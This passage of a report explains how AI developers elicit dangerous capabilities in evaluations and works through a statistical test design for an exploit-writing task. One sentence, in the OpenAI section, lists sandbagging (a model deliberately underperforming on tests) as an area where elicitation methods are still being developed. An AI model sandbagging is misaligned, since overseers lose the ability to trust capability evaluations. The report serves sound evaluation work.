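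The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers have reported with the Code's requirements, covering models such as Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The methods it lists include flexible token limits in computer-security tests and success within five attempts in weapons-related tests. Knowing which methods a developer used is helpful, but it doesn't show that the testers used them as well as a capable misuser would.

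Anthropic's rules on elicitation have become less specific. Its original 2023 policy mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", explaining that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to say how large a buffer should be. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version has no separate rule for elicitation. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to investigate the case for risk, and describes the people whose abilities matter. For known weapons, these are people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, they are a team that might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programmes.

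OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists capability areas for which the company is still developing elicitation techniques. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, these include sandbagging, and OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. On that view, no single failed test can show that a capability is absent. OpenAI has since had to make a decision without a clear negative result. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities in its Astra model, though it didn't claim to have shown that Astra had them.

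Anthropic's 2024 rule allowed testers to stop at what adversaries would probably do, while the Code requires them to match what adversaries are able to do, and to use the state of the art even if adversaries are likely to fall short of it. If the only plausible misusers were students with a chat window, typing prompts might have satisfied the 2024 rule, but the Code would probably still call for tools and fine-tuning. The Code does not require the best conditions anyone could ever supply, because it defines elicitation by what "can likely be attained".

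### A worked design

Suppose a developer wants to support the claim that its model, M, cannot do task X more than 1% of the time. X is to find a planted flaw in a program of about 2,000 lines and write an input that exploits it. M runs only on the developer's servers, and its likely misusers are small criminal groups with some computer security experience.

The testers first have to decide what the 1% is a percentage of. If it refers to single answers, a criminal who makes many attempts could still be likely to succeed. They therefore count all the attempts a criminal would reasonably make at one program as a single trial, with a limit of 50 million tokens and ten submissions. On easier practice problems, M's score stops rising at about 20 million tokens, so the token limit leaves some margin.

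Three experienced testers spend four weeks improving the prompt and harness on practice problems, using a version of M that doesn't refuse. A second team then gets a week to beat their practice score and is promised a bonus for doing so. If it succeeds, the testers adopt its method before going on.

The design has two positive controls. In the first, M gets 20 easy problems in the same format and should solve nearly all of them. If it doesn't, something in the set-up is probably hindering it. In the second, another model, known from earlier work to solve about 20% of problems like X, gets 30 such problems through the same harness. It should solve about six, and the chance that it solves none is about 0.1%, so a score of zero would be a reason to stop and look for a fault.

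Next, the testers choose the number of trials. With a perfect grader and the usual 5% risk of error, either 299 trials with no successes or 473 trials with at most one would support the claim. The longer test is better here because, if M's real success rate is 0.1%, it will support the claim 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the shorter one. The testers have to choose before they start. If they planned 299 trials, saw one success and only then extended the test to 473, their risk of wrongly supporting the claim would rise to about 7.6%.

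If the grader might miss one real success in ten, the longer test needs 526 trials instead of 473. The testers draw 526 different programs at random from a large pool that M can't have seen in training, and run one trial on each. The trials would cost about $32,000 at $60 each, the highest cost per run that AISI reported for its security tasks with this budget.

The margin must allow for later users who find better methods. Making the test easier than the real task is safer than trying to rule out a lower success rate. Ruling out a rate of 0.3%, for example, takes 998 trials without a success even with a perfect grader, and a twentyfold gain like Project Zero's would turn 0.3% into 6%. To make the test easier, the testers tell M in every trial which part of the program contains the flaw, much as causal task decomposition supplies the answer to an earlier step. A later method would have to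 help M more than this hint does. The testers check beforehand that the hint raises the control model's score, since otherwise it provides no margin.

The claim also needs an expiry date. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed periods, with a new evaluation for each. Six months seems a reasonable period for M, and Anthropic has committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months. The claim should lapse sooner if the developer changes M, lets users fine-tune it or loses control of the weights, or if a new harness sharply raises other models' scores on similar problems.

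Suppose the controls work and M solves one of the 526 problems. The developer can then state:

> In October 2026, this version of M solved fewer than 1% of problems of this kind, with 50 million tokens and ten submissions per problem, plus a hint about where to look. If its true rate were 1% or higher, the test would have supported this claim no more than 5% of the time. Small criminal groups using M through our servers, without the hint, are unlikely to do better before 1 May 2027, unless one of the listed changes occurs first.

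The 5% applies only to the measured success rate. The forecast about criminals also depends on the testers' judgment of who those criminals are and how quickly methods will improve. The 1% is an average over the pool, so M might solve a few of the programs every time, and the owner of a particular program would need a separate test of it.
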